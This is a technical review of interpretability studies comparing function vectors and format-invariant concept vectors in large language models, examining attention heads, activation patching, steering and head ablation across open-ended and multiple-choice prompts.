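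The subtraction doesn't create agreement where there is none. Suppose each format had its own concept parts, $a_1$ and $b_1$ in one and $a_2$ and $b_2$ in the other, all orthogonal. The cosine between $A_1$ and $A_2$ would be 0 both before and after the subtraction. Before subtraction, then, a head with a common concept part has a cosine of 0.1 and a head without one has a cosine of 0, which are easy to confuse in noisy data. After subtraction, the cosines are 1 and 0.

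The factor of 3 is arbitrary. If the format part has weight $w$, the cosine for the same concept across formats is $1/(1+w^2)$, which approaches zero as $w$ grows, even though $a$ stays the same. The RSA scores depend only on the order of the pairs, so any weight above 1 gives the same 0 and 0.87, and any weight below 1 swaps them. In a real head, noise would make this change more gradual. RSA therefore measures which attribute dominates a head's activity, and a low concept score doesn't mean that the concept is absent.

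When function vectors from two formats are nearly orthogonal, the vector as a whole is not invariant, but part of it could still be. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a common abstract concept should show up in the cosine, and that near-orthogonal outputs imply there is no concept information that a linear method could read in the same way from both formats. But in the invented example, the dot product with $a$ is 1 for both versions of concept A and 0 for both versions of concept B, so the same linear readout works in both formats. The example's numbers are plausible, since the mean cosine between function vectors with the same question type was 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

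The example is also a case of perfect equivariance, because switching from format 1 to format 2 adds $3(f_2 - f_1)$ to the vector of either concept. Subtracting each format's mean works only because the format adds a fixed vector. If a format rotated the concept parts into new directions, a concept's vectors in the two formats would still differ after the subtraction, and a researcher would have to fit a map between the formats and test it on other concepts.

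Trained networks show this kind of imbalance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. Under RSA, this network looked very similar to networks that had learned only the simple feature and very different from networks that had learned only the complex one. In a language model, the question type could well correspond to the simple feature and the concept to the complex one, though the experiment didn't involve prompts.

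### Activity that works in another format

Patching across formats tests for a shared representation without comparing the directions of a head's outputs. It measures the head's indirect effect as before, but takes the head's mean clean output from a different format than the corrupted prompt. For example, the mean might come from multiple-choice prompts when the corrupted prompt is open-ended. If the indirect effect matches that of a patch from open-ended prompts, the two means are interchangeable for this purpose, regardless of the angle between them.

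The result can depend on the direction of the transfer, which cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts in Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the largest average increase was 0.02. One plausible reason is that activations from open-ended prompts can't help the model match an option to its letter.

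A patch also replaces the head's own output, so some of the gain may come from removing misleading activity caused by the shuffled examples rather than from the activity the patch adds. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a vector to the residual stream without removing anything, but the prompt's own influence remains and can counteract the added vector.

Research on circuits uses a related test called cross-task faithfulness. The model runs on one task, but only the components or connections from another task's circuit keep their normal activity. Everything else receives activity from a corrupted prompt. The score is the share of normal performance that survives. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) point out in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that only the list of connections moves from one task to the other, while all the activity comes from the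 task being tested. A high score means that the same parts are sufficient for both tasks, but not that they carry the same vectors, which a successful patch across formats would suggest.

Two circuits can overlap substantially even when one is not very faithful on the other's task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the circuit for naming the country of a capital and the circuit for naming a word's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for components. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on capitals, while the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories, probably in part because the category circuit was much larger. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were closely correlated (0.86 for components), but much of this correlation came from pairs with very low or very high overlap. At intermediate values, overlap predicted little. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found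 a similar mismatch in a model trained to manipulate sequences. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more components than most pairs did, yet they performed worse than other circuits on tasks they were not extracted from. Low overlap can also be misleading, because a plain count weights all connections equally, and Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

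Failed transfers are harder to interpret than successful ones. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had models judge texts either with a rating from 1 to 5 or with a label such as "Yes" or "No". They identified components that mattered in both formats, recorded their activity on prompts that called for the top rating, and inserted it into labelling prompts where the model would normally give the negative label. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this flipped the label in 99% of cases in Qwen 2.5 7B but in only about 4% in Llama 3.1 8B. Feldhus and colleagues think that both formats share the judgement and that later, format-specific components often fail to pass it on. They acknowledge that, where the transfer fails, the inserted activity could instead be specific to ratings. The flip rates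 alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The same effect on the output

Two vectors might both raise the probability of "sweet" while differing in everything else they do, for instance if one also promotes French words. KL divergence compares all the probabilities at once. Let $q$ be the model's next-token distribution after steering with a vector from the matched format, and $p$ the distribution after steering with a vector from a mismatched one:

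$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the matched vector gives 60% probability to "sweet", 10% to its French equivalent and 30% to everything else. If a mismatched vector gives 50%, 10% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. If the mismatched vector instead gives 10%, 60% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.90.

A low divergence means little unless the vectors change the model's output. Two vectors with no effect both leave the output distribution unchanged, so their divergence is exactly 0. Divergence therefore needs to be reported with the change in the probability of the right answer, especially when comparing a strong kind of vector with a weak one.

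Two vectors can also have the same effect while pointing in very different directions, because later layers don't respond equally to every direction in the residual stream. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector $v$ is roughly $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ gives the output's sensitivity to each dimension. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect in this approximation, however long $v_0$ is. In the earlier example, if later layers responded to $a$ but not to $f_1$ or $f_2$, then $a + 3f_1$ and $a + 3f_2$ would be interchangeable despite their cosine of 0.1.

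Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and test it with five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they extracted two steering vectors from the same prompts by different methods. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the strength of the trait in the resulting text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. The sentiment pair, at −0.54, is the least convincing because its scores would also be similar if neither vector shifted sentiment much, though the two might shift it equally despite pointing partly in opposite directions.

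Nadaf (2026) notes in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found over 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induce the same behaviour. This shows that a model can respond to many unrelated directions in the same way, but they searched for such vectors deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary prompts activate more than a few of them. Nadaf's experiments used vectors extracted from ordinary prompts, with 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models. The cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most about 1% of the variation in how well a vector transferred from one template to the other, beyond what the task explained.

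## Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts: two sets of attention heads

If a model answered antonym questions with one abstract representation of "opposite", the attention heads that carry this representation should be the same ones that drive the model's answers. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Opiełka and colleagues tested this by ranking every attention head in a model twice, once by indirect effect (how much the head raises the probability of the right answer) and once by concept RSA (how strongly the head's output groups prompts by concept, regardless of format).

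The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The seven concepts were antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple" to "fruit"), causes and effects ("rain" to "wet"), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. This gave 21 datasets of 50 prompts each.

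Todd and colleagues measured indirect effects on open-ended English prompts only. Opiełka and colleagues averaged them over all the formats, so heads that matter only in multiple choice could rank high too. The top heads by indirect effect make up the function vector, and the top heads by concept RSA make up the concept vector. When Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' directions, they used only five heads in Llama 70B, two in Qwen 72B and one in each of the smaller models.

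### Grouping by format and grouping by concept

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors differed far more by question type than by concept. Vectors from prompts with the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 across seven concepts, while open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. A function vector for multiple-choice antonyms therefore points in almost the same direction as one for multiple-choice plurals, but is nearly orthogonal to one for open-ended antonyms.

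Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept across all three formats. They also carried some information about format, since those with the same question type had a mean cosine of 0.55. These averages also indicate how much each kind of vector can vary with the concept. If vectors of equal length have a mean cosine of 0.90, they share about nine tenths of their squared length, and only the remaining tenth can differ between antonyms and plurals, whereas nearly half can differ in concept vectors.

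In all four models, concept vectors had a higher concept RSA and a lower format RSA than function vectors. The higher concept RSA is expected, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept-vector heads for it. But the method didn't guarantee that any head would group prompts by concept across formats, or that the heads with the largest effects would do this so poorly.

The same researchers, Opiełka and colleagues, had reported a similar pattern in a 2025 preprint, using only the two Llama models and three verbal concepts (antonyms, categories and translation). They built function vectors from 20 heads in the 8B model and 100 in the 70B model, so the grouping by format doesn't seem to depend on using only a few heads. The open-ended function vectors grouped by concept across languages, but the multiple-choice vectors for antonyms and categories formed a single cluster. Across the 100 heads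 in Llama 70B, activity depended most on whether the model had to find the answer in the prompt or produce it.

The concept vectors in the preprint came from the three heads with the highest concept RSA. Vectors for the same concept had a mean similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This stability depended on having enough examples in the prompt. With only one, the concept vectors in Llama 70B grouped by surface features, much as function vectors do. Adding a second example produced the biggest change towards grouping by concept.

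### How many heads the two rankings share

The next table shows how many heads are near the top of both rankings in the 2026 study. The figures in brackets are the average overlaps expected if the top heads in each ranking were chosen at random, calculated as $K^2/N$.

| Model | Heads in total | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
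| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.08) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 (0.03) | 0 (0.1) | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.08) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors and concept vectors consist of largely different heads. The zeros on the left show that the two rankings don't pick out the same heads, since most of the top ten would match if they did. But this doesn't mean that the two properties exclude each other, because two random sets of ten heads from Llama 70B would have no head in common about 98% of the time.

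With 100 heads, the overlap is about three times the chance level in both Llama models and in Qwen 7B, and more than six times the chance level in Qwen 72B. For Llama 70B, an overlap of six or more heads would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. So heads with large effects are, if anything, somewhat more likely than others to group prompts by concept.

But this excess may not mean much, because both kinds of head tend to lie in similar layers. If both sets of 100 came from the same quarter of Llama 70B's layers, chance alone would give an overlap of about eight, more than the six observed. For Llama 8B, drawing both sets from the same third of the layers would give about 29, almost exactly the number observed. Only a few heads have a measurable indirect effect, and the top 100 in Llama 8B make up a tenth of all its heads, so many of them probably contribute very little to the answer.

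The method could also have missed some heads. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish all seven concepts at once, and they acknowledge that this could overlook a head that represents only antonyms. RSA measures which attribute dominates a head's activity, so a head with a large effect on the answer can score low even if it carries the concept. The overlap table therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that the heads with the largest effect on the answer are not the heads whose overall activity is most alike across formats.

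### What answering a multiple-choice question adds

Some of the difference between formats probably comes from the extra work required by a multiple-choice question, especially matching the right option to its label (symbol binding). *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord et al., 2024) isolated this step with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model tested could reply "yellow", but some failed when they had to choose among four lettered colours.

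Symbol binding can also appear suddenly in training. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved copies of Olmo 7B, an open-weight model, and found that accuracy on the lettered colour questions rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000. The model still did poorly on harder multiple-choice questions then, so it had learned the format before it had the knowledge to answer them.

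To find which layers produce the answer letter, researchers gave a model the same question twice, with the options reordered so that the right answer was A in one prompt and B in the other. They then patched the last token's residual stream from one run into the other. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, the answer switched when the patch came from layer 24 of 32, and a single attention head accounted for most of the change. The important layers were largely the same for the colour questions and for two much harder benchmarks, which suggests that this mechanism depends on the format rather than the subject.

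*Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) describes how such heads, called select-and-copy heads, work. An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one to determine where it takes information from. In a select-and-copy head, the query at the end of the prompt best matches the key at the line break after one of the options, and the head copies the information stored there. Tulchinskii and colleagues treated the option with the best match as the head's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B without examples, one head's answers were correct on 64.0% of the questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while the letters the model gave were correct on 39.2%. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the difference was much smaller (62.5% against 59.1%).

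Tulchinskii and colleagues selected the head on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the HellaSwag gap isn't simply the result of picking the one head in a thousand that happened to score best. Each question also offered "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never right and may have lowered the model's score. Still, the model often seems to have located the right option internally and then given the wrong letter. When they set the outputs of all select-and-copy heads to zero, accuracy fell to near chance.

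Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined the order of these steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They trained linear classifiers to predict the model's answer from its activity at several points in the prompt, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. At the line break after the last option, the classifier could identify the position of the chosen option but not its new letter, while near the end of the prompt it could identify the letter but not the position. So the models seem to choose an option as soon as they have read them all and look up its label afterwards.

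Patching the activity that the classifier relied on had almost no effect on the model's answer when done at the line break or at the word "Answer", but a large effect at the final opening bracket. The early choice can therefore be read from the activity before it directly controls the output. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) reports a similar result at the last token, where a few middle-layer heads copy whichever option they attend to instead of working out the answer.

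This makes the low cosine similarity between formats less surprising. Opiełka and colleagues recorded activity at the final bracket, where much of it presumably helps convert an option into a letter. An open-ended prompt doesn't require that step.

### Words instead of letters

Llama 70B's function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts without labels, in which the model replies with a listed word, so the demand for a letter doesn't explain the separation. These prompts end with a colon, like the open-ended ones, so the final bracket can't be the whole explanation either. The remaining explanations are the presence of the options and the different template, which uses the words "Instruction:" and "Response:", but the test doesn't separate their effects.

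Excluding the heads specific to multiple choice didn't produce a stable vector either. Of the ten heads with the largest effects in Llama 70B's multiple-choice prompts, six weren't in the top ten for either open-ended format. These six could be select-and-copy heads, but Opiełka and colleagues didn't test whether they are. Within multiple choice, the six separated the concepts less well than the three heads common to all formats. But even the common heads' outputs are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

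Another reason activation patching finds format-specific heads may be that researchers usually run it on prompts in a single format. The 2025 preprint tested this for antonyms by ranking heads on English open-ended prompts alone, and then on English, French and multiple-choice prompts together. The top 100 heads overlapped by 89%, so adding formats barely changed which heads patching selected.

### Patching from one format into another

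In the most informative control, Opiełka and colleagues patched across formats in Llama 70B for all six combinations of source and target format.

| Activity from | Inserted into | Largest average effect of one head | Top five heads also in the function vector | Top five heads also in the concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French open-ended | English open-ended | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English open-ended | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
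| English open-ended | French open-ended | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French open-ended | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

No concept vector head ranked in the top five in any combination, while one function vector head, in layer 31 of 80, ranked there every time. This result is better evidence for the separation than the overlap table, because a head whose output is stable across formats should have an advantage when its activity is moved from one format to another. In the last two rows, the effects are so small that the order of the heads may be mostly noise.

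The table also shows that function vector heads carry something useful from one format to another. Inserting multiple-choice activity into English open-ended prompts had 56% of the effect of inserting French open-ended activity (0.23 against 0.41). Inserting it into French prompts had 55% of the effect of inserting English open-ended activity. Open-ended vectors in the two languages point in similar directions, while multiple-choice vectors are nearly orthogonal to both, so multiple-choice activity should have done almost nothing if direction were all that mattered. These are maximum effects from one model, so different heads may have produced the two numbers in each comparison.

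Almost nothing transferred into multiple choice. One plausible reason is that the model must also match an option to its letter. Another is that mismatched examples may harm performance less in multiple-choice prompts, where the model can often pick the only related option without knowing the task, so a patch would have little to restore. The patched signal may also arrive too late. If the models compare the options while reading them, as the results of Wong and colleagues suggest, a signal for "antonym" that arrives only at the final bracket comes after most of that comparison.

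The low numbers for multiple choice are therefore weak evidence that the formats represent antonyms differently. They could arise even if both formats represented the task identically and only the later steps differed. Patching activity at the options instead of at the last token would be a fairer test of whether an open-ended representation can help with multiple choice.

### How nearly orthogonal activity can restore a task

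Transfer from multiple choice succeeds despite the differences between the vectors, which needs an explanation. Opiełka and colleagues think each function vector combines abstract information about the task with information about the format, so that it encodes something like "antonym in multiple choice".

One explanation is that later layers respond mainly to a small part of the function vector that encodes the concept and is the same in both formats. If only about a tenth of the vector's squared length can vary with the concept, even a concept part that was identical in both formats would raise the cosine between them by only about 0.1.

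Studies of other kinds of vectors provide some evidence for such an arrangement. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) used five relations in three formats: symbolic, wordy natural language, and question and answer. Within a small learned set of directions, task vectors grouped by relation and were almost perfectly aligned across formats, while the remaining directions retained more information about the format. None of the three formats had lettered options, though, so the harder comparison between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts is still open.

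The part of the vector that depends on format may also be much the same for every concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors in Qwen 3 8B for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, across several prompt formats. Changing the format moved nearly all the vectors in similar ways. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the movement, compared with 0.2–0.3% for movement in random directions. If function vectors behave like this, subtracting each format's average should bring the two antonym vectors closer together. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test this, because they tried to remove the format by selecting heads. However, the Qwen 3 vectors changed only slightly with the format and didn't come from few-shot prompts, so it's unclear how far the comparison extends to a change as large as open-ended to multiple choice.

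It's also possible that the two formats share no direction for antonyms. Later layers could have learned to respond separately to "antonym in multiple choice" and "antonym in an open-ended question", and to produce an antonym after either. To test for a shared direction, one could patch only the part of the activity that both formats have in common. If there is a shared direction, this should be enough to restore the task.

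Some of the gain may instead come from removing the head's own misleading output. Patching in multiple-choice activity for synonyms would help measure this. If it raised the probability of the right antonym by a similar amount, the gain would have little to do with the concept.

### "Previous" and "next"

Some concepts don't seem to have invariant representations. In their 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next". They posed each concept in three ways. In one, the model continued familiar lists, such as Monday to Tuesday or "a" to "b". In the other two, it had to find the letter or the word nearest to an asterisk on a given side. For example, in the sequence `. a c . * b . d` the previous letter is "c" and the next is "b".

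No head in Llama 70B had a concept RSA above 0.16 for these concepts, while the maximum for the verbal concepts was 0.75. The vectors grouped by the kind of list or by whether the items were letters or words. The model still answered 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the asterisk puzzles correctly, so it could solve many of them without a representation that this method can find.

Opiełka and colleagues connect the missing representation to poor generalization. They gave the model letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" Each prompt included the alphabet, sometimes rearranged. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place and zero with ten or more. When symbols replaced the letters, accuracy was 15%, compared with 10% for guessing. Even among these puzzles, vectors for the same concept formed a separate cluster for each task. Each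 alphabet had only 20 prompts, and the low accuracy with the normal alphabet suggests that the model had trouble with the puzzle itself.

These versions of "next" also differ by much more than prompt format. Knowing that Tuesday follows Monday requires a memorized order, while the asterisk puzzle requires searching the prompt, so one could reasonably call them different tasks. The result is better evidence about how general a concept can be than about whether rephrasing a question changes its representation. Opiełka and colleagues point out that their method detects only linear representations, so a score of 0.16 is compatible with a weak or nonlinear representation of "next". However, the failures on unfamiliar alphabets suggest that the model doesn't make good use of one.

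## Whether the format-invariant representation affects behaviour

Concept vectors come from attention heads whose activity groups prompts by concept in every format. Activation patching hardly ever picks out these heads, so the vectors could be a by-product of training that has no influence on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by steering models with both concept vectors and function vectors.

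### Steering between two tasks

Each test prompt contains three examples of the target concept, such as antonyms, then two English–French translations, then a query such as "salty". Without steering, the models tend to continue with translation, the more recent task. Steering is meant to make them give the antonym instead.

The steering vector $v$ is a function vector or a concept vector averaged over 50 other prompts that show one concept in one format. Opiełka and colleagues added it at the last token of the test prompt, at a chosen layer $\ell$:

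$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Open-ended English prompts give a vector in the matched format, because the target examples in the test prompt are also open-ended and English. French prompts and multiple-choice prompts give mismatched vectors. If $y$ is the right word for the target concept, the measure of success is

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

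averaged over 100 prompts per concept.

Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength and the number of heads separately for each model, using the combination that worked best on antonyms across all formats. The best strength was 10 in three models and 15 in Qwen 72B. The added vector was therefore at least ten times as large as the selected heads' ordinary output, so it may have affected the model more than those heads do in a normal run.

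The next table shows which tokens gained the most probability after "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points. Before steering, "sweet" had a probability of 2%.

| Vector | From English examples | From French examples | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5 | opening bracket +53, "A" +1, line break +1 |
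| Concept vector | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, both meaning "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed the language as well as the antonym relation. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts conveyed the layout, and the tokens it promoted most included no antonym. The concept vector promoted the same three words in the same order whichever prompts it came from, and it worked slightly better when it came from French prompts than from English ones.

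The bracket result is a little odd, because Opiełka and colleagues recorded the multiple-choice vector at an opening bracket, where the next token should be a letter, yet "A" gained only one point. Perhaps the vector represents the whole layout, and the bracket was the first part of it missing from the open-ended prompt.

These figures are for one query, at the layer where each vector worked best in the matched format. The contrast is less clear across all the concepts and models. Function vectors produced the largest gains when the formats matched. When the formats differed, the gains often shrank or disappeared, especially with vectors from multiple-choice prompts, although they persisted for some concepts and models. Concept vectors more often kept a positive effect in every format, but the effect was usually smaller.

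In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts substantially raised the probability of the correct answer in French, while concept vectors left it almost unchanged. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised this probability nearly as much. The Spanish vectors can't have contained anything specific to French, so they probably carried something like "answer in a foreign language", and the translation examples in the test prompt determined which language.

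### Consistency, and a test in Spanish

The KL divergence between the effects of matched and mismatched vectors was lower for concept vectors than for function vectors in all four models, and the difference was larger for multiple choice than for French.

The smaller effects of concept vectors probably explain some of this advantage, but not all of it, since the concept vectors in the "salty" example still raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. A fairer comparison would weaken the function vectors until both kinds had the same effect in the matched format, and then compare their divergence across formats.

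The main experiment also does not show how abstract the concept vectors are, because the antonym examples in the test prompts are always English. A vector encoding "give an English antonym" would work as well as one encoding "give an antonym". To distinguish these possibilities, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three pairs of Spanish antonyms followed by two Spanish–English translations. One prompt ended on *vivo* ("alive"), where the correct answer was *muerto* ("dead").

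Concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, but not of the English antonym or the English translation. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original experiment, but the general pattern was the same. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector makes the model more likely to give an antonym, while the prompt determines the language.

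A simpler explanation is that the vector only weakens translation, leaving the model to follow the three earlier examples. Adding the concept vector for plurals to an antonym prompt would test this. If that boosted "sweet" as much as the antonym vector does, the vector's content would hardly matter.

### Starting a task and adjusting one

Concept vectors have a serious limitation: they do almost nothing in zero-shot prompts, where function vectors can make a model perform the task.

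Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors are needed to start a task, while concept vectors can only adjust one that is already present. The three antonym examples in the mixed prompts already give the model some signal for "antonym" that competes with translation, and the concept vector amplifies that signal.

This would also explain why patching doesn't detect the concept heads. Patching starts from a prompt with shuffled examples, which leaves no coherent task to amplify. A head that strengthens an existing task could have almost no indirect effect on shuffled prompts and still matter when the examples are intact. So the patching results don't show that concept heads have no effect in ordinary use.

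It is still unclear how concept heads and function vector heads relate during normal processing. Opiełka and colleagues propose two hypotheses. In the first, concept heads detect the relation in the examples and function vector heads apply it. They cite earlier work that found one kind of feature inside a language model that is active when a text mentions capital cities, and another that becomes active just before the model names one.

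The second hypothesis is that concept heads are a backup circuit, which works independently of the other set of heads and provides a partly redundant route to the same answer. Other researchers have found that when an experiment disables one component of a model, other components sometimes take over part of its work. The two sets of heads also lie in similar layers, which fits with their working in parallel.

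An experiment could separate the hypotheses by removing each set of heads, alone and together, while the model answers ordinary few-shot prompts. They predict different results:

| Intervention | If concept heads detect and function vector heads execute | If concept heads are a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove concept heads | Accuracy falls, and function vector heads carry less information about the task | Little changes |
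| Remove concept heads but restore the normal output of function vector heads | Accuracy recovers | There is little to recover |
| Remove function vector heads | Accuracy falls, and concept heads can't make up for it | Accuracy falls less than it might, and concept heads affect the answer more than before |
| Remove both | About as bad as removing function vector heads alone | Much worse than removing function vector heads alone |

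The second row is the most informative, because it tests whether concept heads affect the answer through function vector heads. Information only moves up through the layers, so a concept head can influence a function vector head only if it is in a lower layer. The hypotheses don't cover every possibility. For instance, concept heads might make a small contribution of their own in every prompt, which would be neither detection for the other heads nor a backup.

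### Removing heads

One recent study comes close to the first row of that table. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether heads that resemble human brain activity matter for a model's performance, but they also removed heads in order of concept score and, separately, in order of patching score. The task was to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. For example, "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" continues with "risk". The concept scores came from prompts in English words, German words and symbols, each with and without answer options. The options were the words or symbols themselves, without letter labels.

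Across 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, removing either set of heads lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of heads at random. The table shows the largest average drop in accuracy beyond that from random removal.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores (function vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
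| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |

Concept heads therefore seem to be more than a backup, because removing a pure backup should do little harm while the main route, through function vector heads, is intact. But that route was probably damaged by the time the loss peaked, since 19.5% of heads is about 1,000 in a model the size of Llama 70B, and a set that large is bound to include many function vector heads. The random sets also came from all layers, while the top concept heads in Llama 70B lie between layers 22 and 39 of 80, so some of the extra damage may come from the heads' location. A better test would remove concept heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did for induction heads.

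Pinier and colleagues studied repetition heads, which attend to the repeated items in a pattern (the A's in AAABAAA), in more detail. In Llama 70B these heads tend to have high concept scores and lie in similar layers to the concept heads, so they might help build the concept representation. Removing the 130 strongest repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. But in later concept heads, the correlation between the two response formats' similarity structures rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427, and a classifier trained on the intact model could still identify the pattern from these concept heads every time.

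The model's performance fell while its representation of the pattern remained. But the 5.5-point drop is only 11 answers out of 200, and removing random sets of just 25 heads lowered performance by 0 to 8.5 points. The similarity measure is also more lenient than the concept RSA used to build concept vectors. It compares the relations among prompts in one format with those in the other, so it would stay high even if the two formats represented the patterns in entirely different directions. It is therefore closer to a test of equivariance than of invariance.

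This experiment shows that performance can drop even when the concept information is intact. The two hypotheses disagree about what happens when that information is lost, which the experiment doesn't show.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, removed heads in a different setting, everyday reasoning about causes and positions. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. Changing "north" to "south" should change the answer, while changing "painting" to "mountain" should not. They patched each head's activity from the altered problems into the originals. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if the first kind of change had the larger effect on the output, and content-sensitive if the second did.

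In Gemma 4 12B, removing the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the correlation between the model's answers and human accuracy. Removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. The result was similar across 15 models. The effects on accuracy followed the same order, but with much weaker statistical support.

The correlation with human answers is a poor measure of how much a model relies on abstraction, because people's answers to these problems also depend heavily on content. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% said the same when the item was stew. Removing heads that track abstract structure could therefore make a model reason worse without lowering its correlation with human answers. The accuracy results are more relevant,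 but Gemma 4 12B was right only 61% of the time on questions with two options, so its accuracy could drop only 11 points before reaching chance.

Neither kind of head in this experiment corresponds to a concept head, because Studdiford and Lupyan selected both by their effect on the output and varied the objects in a problem, not its format. Their results still provide some independent evidence that a model can represent abstract structure without depending on it much.

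### Heads that are both invariant and causal

In some tasks the same heads appear to be both invariant and causally important. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts made of arbitrary tokens that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. For example:

`iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^`

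The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on associations between them. With two examples, Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these prompts right.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues describe three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the third token as "A" or "B", depending on which earlier token it repeats. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict that the next token is an "A". In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that "A" stands for in the last line, which is "ks".

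Their causal test separates the role from the token. Take a second prompt that follows ABB but has the first two tokens of every line swapped:

`ilege ^ iac ^ iac / yi ^ ptest ^ ptest / ixe ^ ks ^`

The third token of each example is the same as before, and the right answer is still "ks", but the token's role has changed from A to B. Patching a head's activity at those third tokens from the second prompt into the first tests whether the activity encodes the token or its role. If it encodes the token, the answer should not change. If it encodes the role, the model should answer the first prompt as though its rule were ABB, and the answer should shift to "ixe", which is wrong for both original prompts. A fairly small number of heads produced this shift.

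The same heads did well on the other tests. As Yang, Campbell and colleagues removed more of the high-scoring heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had removed nearly all the heads in the model. In RSA, the heads' outputs grouped mainly by role, though they still reflected the specific tokens to some extent. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens.

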